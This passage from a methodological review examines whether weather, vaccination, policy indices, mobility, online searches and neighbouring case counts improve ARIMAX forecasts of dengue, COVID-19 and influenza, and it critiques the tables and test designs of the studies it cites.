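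The full models included minimum temperature, SPEI and wind speed six weeks earlier, a vegetation index four weeks earlier, the genetic diversity of the dengue viruses, and people's movements between districts. Jafari compared them using the continuous ranked probability score, which, like the WIS, assesses the whole forecast distribution.

The covariates slightly improved the forecasts at every horizon from four weeks on when the model had no seasonal component. When the model had one, they made the forecasts worse at every horizon except eight weeks, an exception that Jafari suggests may be due to chance. The seasonal model without covariates was the best overall. Jafari's explanation is that the covariates gave the simpler model seasonal information it lacked, but only added noise to the model that already had this information. The result does not depend on raw temperature alone, because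 the covariates also included SPEI, which measures departures from normal conditions and so should have added new information.

All the models were less accurate during outbreaks, when forecasts matter most. In those weeks the seasonal model again did better without covariates, and the advantage of leaving them out grew with the forecast horizon.

The full models combine weather with genetic and movement data, so their results alone do not show the separate effect of weather. However, Jafari also tested the covariates individually and reports that they improved only the model without seasonality.

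### Dengue in Rio de Janeiro

Chen and Moraga (2025), in *Assessing dengue forecasting methods*, report a more favorable result. They forecast weekly dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro in 2022 and 2023, moving the forecast origin forward a week at a time and training each model on the previous six years. They compared an ARIMA model with two ARIMAX models, one using temperature and humidity from the same week and the other using their values from one to four weeks earlier.

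| Weeks ahead | RMSE, no weather | RMSE, same-week weather | RMSE, lagged weather | MAPE, no weather | MAPE, lagged weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 128 | 125 | 18% | 25% |
| 2 | 179 | 182 | 168 | 25% | 37% |
| 3 | 222 | 223 | 201 | 31% | 40% |
| 4 | 277 | 279 | 247 | 36% | 40% |
| 8 | 462 | 473 | 415 | 56% | 55% |
| 12 | 583 | 598 | 537 | 65% | 73% |

In Chen and Moraga's study, adding same-week weather raised the RMSE at every horizon. Lagged weather lowered the RMSE at horizons of two weeks or more, by as much as 11% at four weeks, but raised the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) at every horizon except eight weeks. Chen and Moraga conclude that weather significantly improved accuracy, but the effect depended on the lag and the error measure. Lagged weather probably improved forecasts during epidemics, which dominate the RMSE, and worsened them in quiet periods, which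 count for more in the MAPE. A health department preparing for an epidemic might accept that trade-off.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of weather, because Chen and Moraga's equation for ARIMAX has seasonal terms and their equation for ARIMA does not. The timing of the gain is also a reason for caution. Weather did not reduce the error one week ahead, when all the lagged values are already known. The improvement begins two weeks ahead, when the model needs weather from after the forecast date. If the test used observed values for that weather, some of the gain would disappear in practice.

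### Forecasting systems and challenges

Several dengue forecasting systems that use weather have outperformed seasonal averages. D-MOSS has produced monthly forecasts for Vietnam's 63 provinces since 2019, using recent cases, climate forecasts and other data. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) assessed the forecasts D-MOSS issued up to September 2022. Their RMSE was 25.7 cases per 100,000, compared with 31.3 when each province's average for the time of year was used as the forecast. The improvement was 15% one month ahead and 27% six months ahead.

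D-MOSS was less accurate at six months than at one, but its advantage over the seasonal average grew because the average's error rose from 24 to 35. Campbell and colleagues see the larger gain at long horizons as a sign that climate forecasts are valuable. However, some of the pattern may come from the way the baseline was built, since an average of data going back to 2002 should change little in five months.

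Two other systems show similar advantages. In *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* (2016), forecasts made three months before the 2014 World Cup in Brazil identified 57% of the areas that turned out to have high dengue risk, compared with 33% for seasonal averages. In *Climate variation and serotype competition drive dengue outbreak dynamics in Singapore* (2025), a model with climate data and information on the circulating virus types scored 32% better than a seasonal baseline when forecasting eight weeks ahead. It used the best approximation of each covariate available on the forecast date.

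These comparisons show that the systems are useful, but not how much weather data adds to their accuracy. In Mexico, forecasts based on recent cases and seasonality, with no weather data, outperformed a seasonal average. Comparing each system's accuracy with and without weather data would measure the contribution.

Forecasting challenges have the same limitation, because the competing models differ in many ways. *An open challenge to advance probabilistic forecasting for dengue epidemics* (2019) compared 16 teams on eight years of data from Peru and Puerto Rico and found that forecasts made early in the season needed the most improvement.

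In Brazil's 2024 dengue forecasting challenge, the organizers gave six teams climate data as well as case counts for five states. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* (2025) reports that no model was consistently the best. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center entered a model with temperature, precipitation and drought indicators. In *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks*, the center reports that its model was among the best during the record 2024 epidemic, which departed from the normal seasonal pattern. Weather anomalies should help most in such a season, but the report of the model's performance comes from its developers.

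The best model can also depend on the forecast horizon. Fuad, Milki and Al Aziz (2026), in *Tactical vs. strategic*, compared methods for forecasting dengue in Bangladesh with weather, population and virus-type data. A seasonal ARIMAX model ranked first for one-step-ahead forecasts, but no method was best at every horizon.

### When weather has helped

The table covers the studies that compared forecasts with and without environmental covariates. Negative changes are improvements.

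| Study | Covariates and lags | Test period | Change in forecast error | Needed data from after the forecast date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, Fuzhou (Zheng and colleagues) | PM10, 5 months | January–September 2023 | RMSE −3.5%; not reported for weather | Yes, from the sixth month |
| Tuberculosis, eastern China (Li and colleagues) | Precipitation, air pressure or humidity, 0–2 months | 2018 | RMSE −3% to −24% | Yes, for at least 10 of 12 months |
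| Dysentery, Beijing (Yan and colleagues) | Temperature, 2 and 7 months; rainfall, 12 months | 2005–2012 | RMSE −4% | Yes, from the third month |
| Dengue, Mexico (Johansson and colleagues) | Temperature, precipitation or humidity, 1–4 months | 1990–2007 and 2008–2012 | No consistent improvement over seasonal models | No |
| Dengue, Thailand (Jafari) | Temperature, SPEI and wind, 6 weeks, with other covariates | Within 2013–2022 | Worse than the seasonal model at nearly every horizon | Yes, beyond 6 weeks |
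| Dengue, Rio de Janeiro (Chen and Moraga) | Temperature and humidity, 1–4 weeks | 2022–2023 | RMSE +1% at 1 week, −11% at 4 weeks | Yes, from 2 weeks |

Weather helped most consistently in models without seasonal terms, but in Mexico and Thailand, adding seasonal terms worked better than adding weather. The most credible improvement over a seasonal model was in Jalisco, because it appeared in two separate periods and the forecasts required no future weather data. But Jalisco was one success among 17 states, so the improvement could be luck.

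Weather is most likely to improve a seasonal model's forecasts when conditions differ markedly from normal and have not yet affected case counts. For dengue, this means forecasts about one to two months ahead in places where temperature or rainfall varies a lot from year to year. For influenza and dysentery, weather affects case counts so quickly that weather already observed can improve forecasts only a week or two ahead, and monthly data are too coarse to show the improvement.

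Some of the largest forecast errors occurred in epidemics that probably had causes other than weather. D-MOSS had its largest errors in June, the month when dengue surged unusually early in Vietnam in 2022. Campbell and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 restrictions had reduced dengue transmission, leaving more people susceptible when the restrictions ended. Temperature and rainfall data would not have revealed such an increase in susceptibility. Fuzhou's record influenza epidemic also came soon after China lifted its restrictions.

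## Do vaccination counts and policy indices improve the forecasts?

Tests on COVID-19 give little reason to expect vaccination counts or indices of government restrictions to improve forecasts. Adding these covariates has made some ARIMAX forecasts better and others worse, and few studies tested either one separately. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios, 2025), one of the more detailed comparisons, uses two years of daily data from Cyprus.

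### Two years of COVID-19 in Cyprus

Komodromos and colleagues combined daily case counts with hospital, vaccination, policy and weather data. The data run from October 2020 to December 2022 and include five waves, the largest from December 2021 to April 2022. They made forecasts for each of the next seven days using ARIMAX and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees.

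The researchers started with many more variables than they kept, ranking them with two automatic methods and then removing some by hand. Individual policies such as workplace closures hardly changed for months at a time, so the only policy variable they kept was the overall stringency index. Most first and second doses were given during the training period, so they used average daily vaccinations across all doses. They dropped precipitation because most days were dry. The final set had 13 infection variables, the days of the week, and nine variables from outside the case series.

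The study splits the data into training and test periods in three ways. Training ends halfway through the largest wave in the first split, a few days into that wave in the second, and as the final wave begins in the third. The first and third test periods both include most of the final wave, so they are not independent.

Komodromos and colleagues removed one group of variables at a time from the XGBoost model to measure what each group contributed. The table shows the average MAPE over the seven days.

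| Variables in XGBoost | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selected variables | 24.9% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Without vaccinations | 23.0% | 25.9% | 22.8% |
| Without the stringency index | 29.0% | 25.7% | Not tested |
| Without weather | 33.7% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Without hospital data | 25.1% | 26.1% | 29.9% |
| Infection variables and days of the week only | 28.7% | 24.6% | 24.3% |

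Removing vaccinations lowered the error in all three splits, although the reduction in the second was smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. Removing the stringency index raised the error by about four percentage points in the first split and lowered it slightly in the second. The researchers left the third split out of the stringency test because the index never changed during that test period.

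Weather seems to matter most in the first split, but that result is hard to interpret. Removing weather alone gave an error of 33.7%, while removing all external variables, including weather, gave 28.7%. The 33.7% error therefore partly reflects how much the other external variables worsen the forecasts when weather is missing.

For ARIMAX, the study compares only whole blocks of variables.

| Variables in ARIMAX | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
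|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on the previous seven days | 30.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| All infection variables and days of the week | 18.9% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus hospital data, stringency index and weather | 17.7% | 23.3% | 21.9% |

The large improvement came from calendar variables and from variables that describe the epidemic itself, such as a seven-day average of cases. Adding the outside data then improved the forecasts in one split and worsened them in two, raising the average error from 20.4% to 21.0%. Komodromos and colleagues used the model without outside data for their later ARIMAX forecasts.

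The researchers dropped vaccination counts after seeing the XGBoost results, so none of these ARIMAX models includes them, and the study provides no evidence about their effect in ARIMAX. The researchers added and removed the stringency index together with weather and hospital data, so its own effect is also unknown.

The paper does not report which covariate values ARIMAX used for the forecast days. If it used the observed values, its inputs included data on hospital patients and weather that a forecaster would not yet have had, and the gain in the first split would probably be smaller in practice.

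### What the stringency index measures

The index comes from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of government policies that Thomas Hale and colleagues described in 2021. It is the average of nine scores, each from 0 to 100. Eight are for restrictions: closing schools, closing workplaces, canceling public events, limiting gatherings, closing public transport, ordering people to stay at home, restricting travel within the country, and restricting international travel. The ninth is for public information campaigns. The score for a policy in force is

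I = 100 × [v − 0.5(F − f)]/N

Here v is the policy's level and N is the highest level on its scale. F is 1 if the tracker distinguishes between local and national versions of the policy, and f is 1 if the policy applies nationwide. A policy that is not in force scores zero. For example, an order to close some types of workplace is level 2 out of 3, so it scores 66.7 if it covers the whole country and 50 if it covers one region. Extending it from one region to the whole country raises the index by 16.7/9, or about 1.9 points.

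The equal weights are a problem for forecasting. Closing every school adds 11.1 points to the index, and so does closing the borders completely. An ARIMAX model with one coefficient for the index therefore assigns both the same effect on cases, even if the virus is already spreading widely and travelers no longer make much difference.

The stringency index leaves out mask rules, testing, contact tracing and vaccination. The tracker's Containment and Health Index includes them, and *Vaccination strategies and transmission of COVID-19* (2021) used that index in its models of daily cases. Neither index measures whether people obey the rules, or how many stay home without an order.

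Both indices can also stay constant for months. In Cyprus, the stringency index did not change after May 2022, and Komodromos and colleagues could not tell whether policy had stayed the same or data collection had stopped. Differencing turns a constant index into a series of zeros, which add nothing to the forecast. Even in an active period, a government may change its rules only a few times in each wave, so hundreds of days of data contain few policy changes for estimating the coefficient.

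Komodromos and colleagues differenced the nonstationary covariates twice, first against the value seven days earlier and then from day to day. If the index rises from 50 to 70 and stays there, the result is 20 on the first day, −20 a week later and zero on every other day. The differenced index still represents a lasting effect if the model differences the cases in the same way. Otherwise, the model gives the restrictions an effect on the first day only and the opposite effect a week later. The paper does not report the ARIMA orders, so it is unclear which applies.

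### When policy responds to cases

Governments tighten restrictions because cases are rising, which can make effective restrictions look harmful. Suppose each point on the index prevents two cases, and the government raises the index by half a point for each extra case:

y = −2s + u

s = 0.5y + v

Here y and s are the departures of cases and the index from their averages. The term u stands for everything else that affects cases, and v for changes in the index that have nothing to do with cases, such as a planned reopening of schools. If u and v are independent, an ordinary regression of cases on the index estimates the coefficient as

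(−2σᵥ² + 0.5σᵤ²)/(σᵥ² + 0.25σᵤ²)

where σᵤ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of u and v. If σᵤ is 20 cases and σᵥ is 5 points, the estimate is 150/125, or 1.2. Each point of restrictions then appears to add 1.2 cases, although it really prevents two. If σᵥ is 20 points, the estimate is −1.2, which has the right sign but is still too small. The regression gets close to the true effect only if most changes in policy have causes other than the epidemic.

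Using the index from two weeks earlier reduces the problem, since this week's cases cannot have influenced a decision made two weeks ago. But the cases of two weeks ago influenced both that decision and this week's cases. The autoregressive terms account for much of this shared influence if the model describes the epidemic's own course well. They can't account for information that officials had but that isn't in the model, such as reports of a more contagious variant.

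A coefficient with the wrong sign can still improve a forecast. If a government always tightens the rules when its advisers expect a surge, stricter rules are a useful warning of one. The forecasts fail when the government starts to respond differently, for example by leaving the rules unchanged during a large but mild wave. The model also can't tell a health minister what will happen if the restrictions end, which is the question a minister is most likely to ask. With a coefficient of 1.2, it would predict that ending them leads to fewer cases.

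### Counting vaccinations

Cumulative doses only rise, so they can correlate spuriously with cases. The choice of equation also matters more for them than for weather. In a regression with ARIMA errors, differencing turns cumulative doses into weekly doses. If cases are logged and each percentage point of coverage has a coefficient of −0.01, going from 30% to 31% lowers cases by about 1%, once. In the equation that differences only the cases, with the same coefficient, 30% coverage lowers the ratio of each week's cases to the previous week's by about 26%. The second equation is closer to how vaccination works, because people vaccinated months ago can still slow the spread.

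The delay between a dose and its effect is long and variable. In Belo Horizonte, Brazil, the recommended gap between two doses in 2021 was two to four weeks for one vaccine and up to 12 weeks for another (Dias, Diniz and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting COVID-19 cases in Belo Horizonte—Brazil taking into account mobility and vaccination*). Immunity then takes more time to develop, so no single lag fits a count that combines all these doses. The slow effect also means that vaccination counts can add little to a one-week forecast, since coverage changes by only a few percentage points in a week and recent cases already reflect earlier vaccinations.

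*A comprehensive statistical analysis of COVID-19 trends* (Lei, 2025) found no sign that vaccination counts helped predict weekly cases in the United States. A Granger test with seven weekly lags gave an F statistic of 0.24 and a p-value of 0.97. Covariates with no predictive value produce an F of about 1 on average, so the vaccination counts improved the fit even less than would be expected by chance.

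Lei added vaccinations to an ARIMA model of cumulative cases and made three forecasts for the following three months. The second and third forecasts appear in the supplement to *A comprehensive statistical analysis of COVID-19 trends*.

| End of training data | RMSE without vaccinations | RMSE with vaccinations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2021 | 4.08 million | 4.01 million | −2% |
| December 26, 2021 | 8.29 million | 9.58 million | +16% |
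| September 25, 2022 | 2.65 million | 0.62 million | −77% |

The second forecast covered the winter wave of Omicron, a variant that infected many vaccinated people. The model's vaccination coefficient was estimated from data on earlier variants, against which the vaccines prevented more infections, and those data contained no sign of the change.

The 77% improvement in the third forecast probably has little to do with vaccination, because the two models seem to have had different training data. In the first two comparisons, each week of training data adds about 25 points to the AIC. The third ARIMAX model has an AIC of 3,795, or about 27 points for each of the 143 weeks since January 2020. The ARIMA model without vaccinations has an AIC of 2,435. At 26 points per week, that implies about 94 weeks of data, which matches the number of weeks since vaccination began in December 2020.

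In *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 spread according to protective behavior and vaccination*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report better results for vaccination combined with mask wearing. They used a regression with ARIMA errors to model the weekly growth of cases in Canada, France, Italy and Israel. A weekly survey asked people how often they wore a mask outside the home, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (always). They lagged the covariates by two weeks, so a forecaster who updated the model every week or two would already know the values needed.

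Cheng and colleagues compared six models on the last 30% of their data from January to November 2021, a period of about 14 weeks. The model with masks and vaccination had the lowest RMSE in almost every country. In Canada, when masks were the only covariate, a one-point rise on the mask scale was associated with 55% fewer cases than expected two weeks later. National averages seldom change that much, and a rise of 0.1 would correspond to a drop of about 8%.

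The contribution of vaccination is less clear. Full vaccination was not associated with slower growth in cases, but in most of the countries it was associated with fewer deaths and intensive-care patients. Komodromos and colleagues also point out that the vaccines prevented severe illness better than infection. Vaccination counts may therefore be more useful for forecasting hospital admissions or deaths than for forecasting cases.

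For the Omicron period, Cheng and colleagues had fewer than 20 weeks of data and compared the models only by AICc, which was lowest for the model without covariates. Booster doses still had a significant negative coefficient in all four countries, but any rising series might have had one. Case growth slows and then turns negative over a wave, while the number of boosters increases.

The largest reported gain comes from *Enhancing COVID‐19 Forecasting Accuracy in Malaysia Using a Hybrid ARIMA‐LSTM Model*, by Mahmud, Musa and colleagues (2026). They combined ARIMAX with a neural network that models the ARIMAX errors, and forecast daily cases in August and September 2021. Adding temperature, rainfall, vaccinations and population density lowered the RMSE from 1,856 to 949. Population density was the same every day, so it can't have contributed. The paper's "vaccination rate" was the cumulative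 number of doses, which reached 41 million.

Several details make this gain doubtful. Mahmud and colleagues also changed the ARIMA orders when they added the covariates, so the covariates may not explain the whole gain. The MAE fell by half, but the MAPE fell only from 7.55% to 6.61%. On September 14, cases dropped from 19,198 to 16,073, and the model predicted 16,558. Neither cumulative doses nor the weather seems likely to predict such a sudden drop. According to the published equation, the network receives the ARIMAX error for the day it is forecasting, which can't be calculated until that day's cases are known. If the program follows the equation, each forecast depends on the case count it is meant to predict.

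### Measuring movement instead of rules

Mobility data reflect people's behaviour more directly than policy indices do. Google's mobility reports, which many COVID-19 studies used, give the percentage change in visits to shops, parks, stations, workplaces and other places compared with January and early February 2020. These changes reflect both compliance with the rules and voluntary caution, which a policy index does not measure.

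Researchers disagree about how long movement takes to affect reported cases. *Vaccination strategies and transmission of COVID-19* used a lag of 14 days for both mobility and policy, following an earlier study. *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* (2023) used 21 days in its ARIMAX model, but cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found that lags of 8 to 10 days gave accurate forecasts. Some of the difference may reflect real variation in the delay, which depends on how quickly people get tested and how quickly laboratories report.

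Yang and Shaman (2023), in *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, forecast cases and deaths in ten US states up to 26 weeks ahead, each week from July 2020 to August 2021 and from December 2021 to September 2022. They compared an ARIMA model with four ARIMAX models, which used mobility, a seasonal curve, both, or both plus vaccinations. They derived the seasonal curve from local temperature and humidity, using a relation estimated for influenza. The models with mobility had an unusual advantage because they used its actual future values whenever these existed, but the model with only the seasonal curve still performed best overall.

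The model with vaccinations produced forecasts in fewer than half of the weeks because R's auto.arima function could not estimate the model's parameters in the others. This may be partly because the vaccination covariate was zero every week until December 2020, and the coefficient of a covariate that never changes cannot be estimated.

Dias and colleagues used the Prophet program to forecast mobility in Belo Horizonte from lockdown dates, rather than assuming future mobility was known. They then used that forecast in a seasonal ARIMAX model of daily cases. The training data ended in February 2021, and the test covered the next 28 days.

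| Mobility covariate | RMSE, daily cases | Forecast total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 621 | 22,822 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 579 | 27,436 |
| Parks | 664 | 22,712 |
| Transit stations | 599 | 32,245 |
| All four | 630 | 28,385 |

The actual total was 27,666. The model with visits to groceries and pharmacies came within 1% of it, but its RMSE of 579 is large compared with an average of 988 cases a day, so the total was close largely because errors canceled out. The study gives no result for the same 28 days without a covariate, so it is unclear whether mobility improved the forecast. One of the lockdowns began on March 5, five days into the test period, so a forecaster working at the end of February might not have known about it.

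Dias and colleagues noticed that pharmacy visits increased when cases peaked, and they describe pharmacies as a thermometer for the city's health. The visits probably rose because people were ill. The epidemic drives this covariate, as it does restrictions, but here that is an advantage because sick people may buy medicine before their cases are officially counted.

The four mobility series also overlap, since one trip can include a station, a shop and a pharmacy. The coefficient for shops and recreation was 4.2 cases per percentage point when that series was used alone, but −16.8 with all four in the model, which taken literally would mean that more visits to shops and recreation venues prevent infections.

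*How do the smart travel ban policy and intercity travel pattern affect COVID-19 trends?* (2022) found that adding intercity traffic alone did not improve forecasts of weekly cases in Iran. Adding both earlier traffic and earlier confirmed cases lowered the test-period MAPE for weekly deaths by 82%. Most of that gain probably came from the confirmed cases, because people usually test positive some time before they die.

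Google stopped updating its mobility reports in October 2022, so a forecaster today would also need a different source of mobility data.

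## Do online searches and case counts from other places improve the forecasts?

Online searches and case counts from other places have both improved influenza forecasts in the United States, though search data helped only after extensive cleaning. They have an advantage over weather and policy indices because they track the epidemic itself, whatever is driving it. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) tests search data in an ARIMAX model in detail.

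### Searches and influenza admissions in the United States

Djorno and colleagues forecast weekly hospital admissions for influenza one week ahead, for the whole country and for each state, from October 2022 to April 2024. Their covariates came from Google Trends, which reports how often people in a given place search for a term, on a scale where 100 is the term's peak. They used an ARIMAX(1,1,1) and refitted it every week on the latest 104 weeks:

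Δyₜ = μ + φΔyₜ₋₁ + θεₜ₋₁ + Σβₖxₖₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of admissions in week t, and xₖₜ is the volume of the kth search term, or group of terms, in that week. Because the equation differences only the admissions, it relates search volume to the weekly change in admissions. Near the peak of a wave, high search volumes with positive coefficients still raise the forecast, so the model can predict a fall only if the other terms outweigh them.

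### Cleaning the search data

Google Trends uses a random sample of searches and draws a new one each day, so two downloads of the same past weeks can differ. It also reports zero when searches for a term fall below a privacy threshold. When Djorno and colleagues repeatedly downloaded data on 161 terms for 52 places, the share of zeros rose from 64% on February 11, 2024, to 84% two weeks later, possibly because Google had changed its method.

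To reduce the number of zeros, the researchers grouped rare terms. They began with 28,580 series (about 550 per place), kept the 814 that had few zeros, and discarded about two-thirds, mostly because these were almost entirely zeros. They sorted the remaining 8,841 into 341 groups using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every series on its own and repeatedly merges the most highly correlated ones. They then asked Google for the combined search volume of each group, which is more likely to exceed the privacy threshold.

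In Tennessee, for example, the series for "cold virus" was zero in 96% of weeks, "high fever" in 63% and "symptoms of pneumonia" in 86%. Adding the three downloaded series together still left zeros in 60% of weeks, because Google had already removed the small values. Requesting the three terms as one query reduced this to 40%.

The next step was to smooth the noisier series. A smoothing spline is a curve f that minimizes

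Σ(xₜ − fₜ)² + λ∫(f″)²dt

The first term keeps the curve close to the data, and the second penalizes sharp bends. A larger λ gives a smoother curve. If an analyst fits the curve to the whole series, January's searches affect the smoothed value for December, which gives the model information that a forecaster in December wouldn't have. Djorno and colleagues avoided this by fitting the curve to a window of recent weeks, keeping only its last value, and moving the window forward a week.

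A trailing average also uses only past data, but it delays turning points. If weekly search volumes are 20, 40, 80, 60 and 30, they peak in the third week. The three-week trailing average is 47, 60 and 57 in weeks three to five, so it peaks a week late. This delay would cancel much of the benefit of a covariate that is only slightly ahead of the official count.

Finally, the researchers removed long-term trends, which can arise when people change the words they use or when Google changes its data collection, as it did in 2011, 2016 and 2022. They estimated a straight or curved trend from the training data and subtracted it from the whole series. If neither fitted, they differenced the series. Without this step, a steady rise in searches would make the model predict ever larger weekly increases in admissions.

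### What the cleaning achieved

The table gives each model's mean squared error (MSE) as a multiple of the error of an ARIMA(1,1,1) without searches.

| Search data in the model | Relative MSE, national | Relative MSE, states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

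Fully cleaned search data improved the forecasts, reducing RMSE, the error measure most studies report, by 35% nationally and 13% for the states. The state figure gives most weight to large states, because their errors in admissions are larger, but 88% of states had a lower error with cleaned data. Raw search data made the forecasts worse overall and helped in only four places.

Grouping made the largest difference. It also reduced the number of covariates, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers kept the 2% of raw terms and the 25% of cleaned terms that correlated most strongly with admissions in the training data. That left about 11 raw covariates for a typical place, but only five or six cleaned ones. Estimating coefficients for 11 useless covariates from 104 weeks of data would raise the mean squared error by about 12%. The national error rose by 54%, so the raw searches probably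 also worsened the forecasts in another way, for example because the relation between searches and admissions changed after the training period.

### How certain the gain is

For the national forecasts, a paired t-test found no significant difference between the two models' average errors (p = 0.37), but a Diebold–Mariano test found a significant difference in their accuracy (p = 0.044). The paper does not specify whether the t-test used signed errors. If it did, the results are compatible, because positive and negative errors cancel in the average. A model that alternates between 100 admissions too high and 100 too low has the same average error as one that alternates between 10 too high and 10 too low, although the second is far more accurate.

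The Diebold–Mariano result is borderline. The statistic was 1.73, and the p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only whether searches help. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. With 80 independent, normally distributed errors, a 58% reduction in mean squared error would typically produce a statistic above 3. The lower value suggests that much of the gain came from a few weeks with very large errors.

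A t-test on all 4,080 state forecasts gave a p-value of about 0.000003. Errors in different states are related, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 4,080 independent forecasts.

The ARIMA model in the comparison also had no seasonal terms, so some of the gain may simply reflect the time of year.

The admissions data were also limited. Hospitals were not required to report influenza admissions until February 2022, so Djorno and colleagues used other influenza surveillance to extend the series back to 2012. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (2025) introduced this method and found that it greatly improved ARIMA's forecasts. Compared with a forecast repeating the latest value, ARIMA's error was 11% to 22% lower with the longer series but at least about 21% higher with the short one. Outside data can therefore improve forecasts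 by filling in missing history, even when they are not used as a covariate.

### A head start on the official count

Djorno and colleagues forecast each week's admissions using searches from that same week. This is possible because Google Trends is available immediately, while admissions data arrive a week late. On January 15, for example, a forecaster might have admissions for the week ending January 7 and searches for the week ending January 14. The "one-week-ahead" forecast is then for the week that has just ended, which epidemiologists call a nowcast. This is useful, but it does not establish that searches would improve a forecast of next week's admissions.

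The benefit also depends on how slowly official data arrive. In Jiangxi, doctors report influenza cases within 24 hours of diagnosis. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* added up searches for eight terms on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Of the 13 candidate covariates, this index had the strongest same-day correlation with influenza, at 0.80. But after prewhitening, it lagged reported cases by a day, while online prescriptions for influenza drugs led them by 14 days. A search index that moves with cases can fill in a missing week of data in the United States, but in Jiangxi the case count is already available.

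*Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025) adds searches for the word "dengue" to a seasonal ARIMA model. According to the study, dengue causes the searches, but forecasting requires only a stable relation between illness and searching.

### When the relation changes

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of search data. The model, which grew out of a 2009 paper by Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues, used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. It relied on the relation between searches and illness without checking that relation against recent official counts. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) concluded in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the model's large errors were mostly avoidable.

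In February 2013, Nature reported that Google Flu Trends' estimates were more than double the CDC figures they were designed to predict. Lazer put the overestimate at 130% at that winter's peak and noted that the estimates had been far too high for three years.

Lazer and colleagues named two causes of Google Flu Trends' errors. The first was "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace conventional data instead of supplementing them. The second was "algorithm dynamics", meaning that Google kept changing its search engine and people changed how they used it. News coverage can also distort search data, since a frightening report may lead healthy people to search for symptoms.

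Regularly recalibrating Google Flu Trends against CDC data produced better estimates than either source alone. An ARIMAX model makes a similar correction because its forecasts start from recent official counts. If a news story doubles the number of searches, the next forecast may be too high, but the official count then corrects the level of later forecasts. Without recalibration, Google Flu Trends could be wrong in the same direction for months.

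Later work combined search data with past official surveillance data. Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019), in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, extended the use of searches from doctor visits to hospital admissions. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* (2021) used a survey to reweight search volumes before adding them to a seasonal ARIMA model of US influenza-like illness. This lowered the RMSE of one-week-ahead forecasts by 10%, from 0.261 to 0.234 percentage points. The percentage error fell only from 8.3% to 8.1%, so the gain probably came mainly from weeks with a lot of influenza.

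News may affect searches even more when the disease is in birds, because people cannot be searching for their own symptoms. Soltani, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Social Media and Google Trends to Identify Waves of Avian Influenza*, forecast weekly cases of avian influenza worldwide. They added Google searches and posts on the social network X to a seasonal ARIMA model and measured accuracy by R² over 13 weeks.

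| Covariates | R², same week | R², three weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| X posts | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Google searches | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Posts from three weeks earlier seem very helpful, but the test covered only 13 weeks, and Soltani and colleagues chose the three-week lag because it gave the best result. The first row suggests how unstable the scores are. Its two models have no covariates and apparently differ only in their training data, which covered 52 weeks for the first and 49 for the second. The shorter training period lowered R² by more than searches and posts from the same week raised it.

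Soltani and colleagues ran each model 30 times from random starting values and found that the covariates significantly raised the average score. But repeated runs on the same 13 weeks measure how much the fitting procedure varies, not whether the covariates would help in other weeks.

### Searches among other COVID-19 indicators

Searches for a distinctive symptom may be less sensitive to the news. McDonald and colleagues tested searches about the loss of smell or taste on COVID-19 data from 2020, alongside a survey and three measures from insurance claims. They forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead, which is harder than nowcasting.

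Two of the insurance measures helped most at short horizons, and the survey helped most at long ones. Searches helped less on average, though they had an advantage when cases were rising. UBC's *Your Google symptom searches could improve COVID modelling* (2022), a summary from McDonald's university, reports that the indicators gave a benefit of about two to four extra days. The best models scored only about 20% better than a forecast that repeated the latest value, and about 10% better at the longest horizons.

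The finding about online searches has two weaknesses, which work in opposite directions. Google published the search data at least a week late throughout 2020, but the researchers assumed no delay, reasoning that Google could have released them sooner. A forecaster at the time would have gained less from them. Google also withheld the data for about two-thirds of the regions on an average day to protect privacy, and the researchers entered zeros for the missing values. More complete data might have improved the forecasts further.

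McDonald and colleagues also measured how far each indicator led cases. The lead was clearer when cases were flat or falling than when they were rising, which may be why most indicators gave little warning of a surge. An insurance measure that barely improved forecasts of case rates helped predict whether cases would rise by at least 25% in a week, so a covariate can be useful for one task but not for another.

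### Admissions in the rest of the country

Case counts from other places are easier to use than searches, since the same surveillance system usually collects them in the same way. Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026), in *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*, compared four covariates for forecasting influenza admissions in the 48 contiguous US states from 2022 to 2024:

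- average temperature
- average admissions for that week of the year
- average admissions in adjacent states
- average admissions across the contiguous United States

All four entered the models with a lag of one week. Felix and colleagues combined them with different model-building methods, which gave 29 approaches. They compared the WIS of each approach with that of two baselines, an automatically tuned ARIMA model and the standard baseline of the FluSight forecasting contest.

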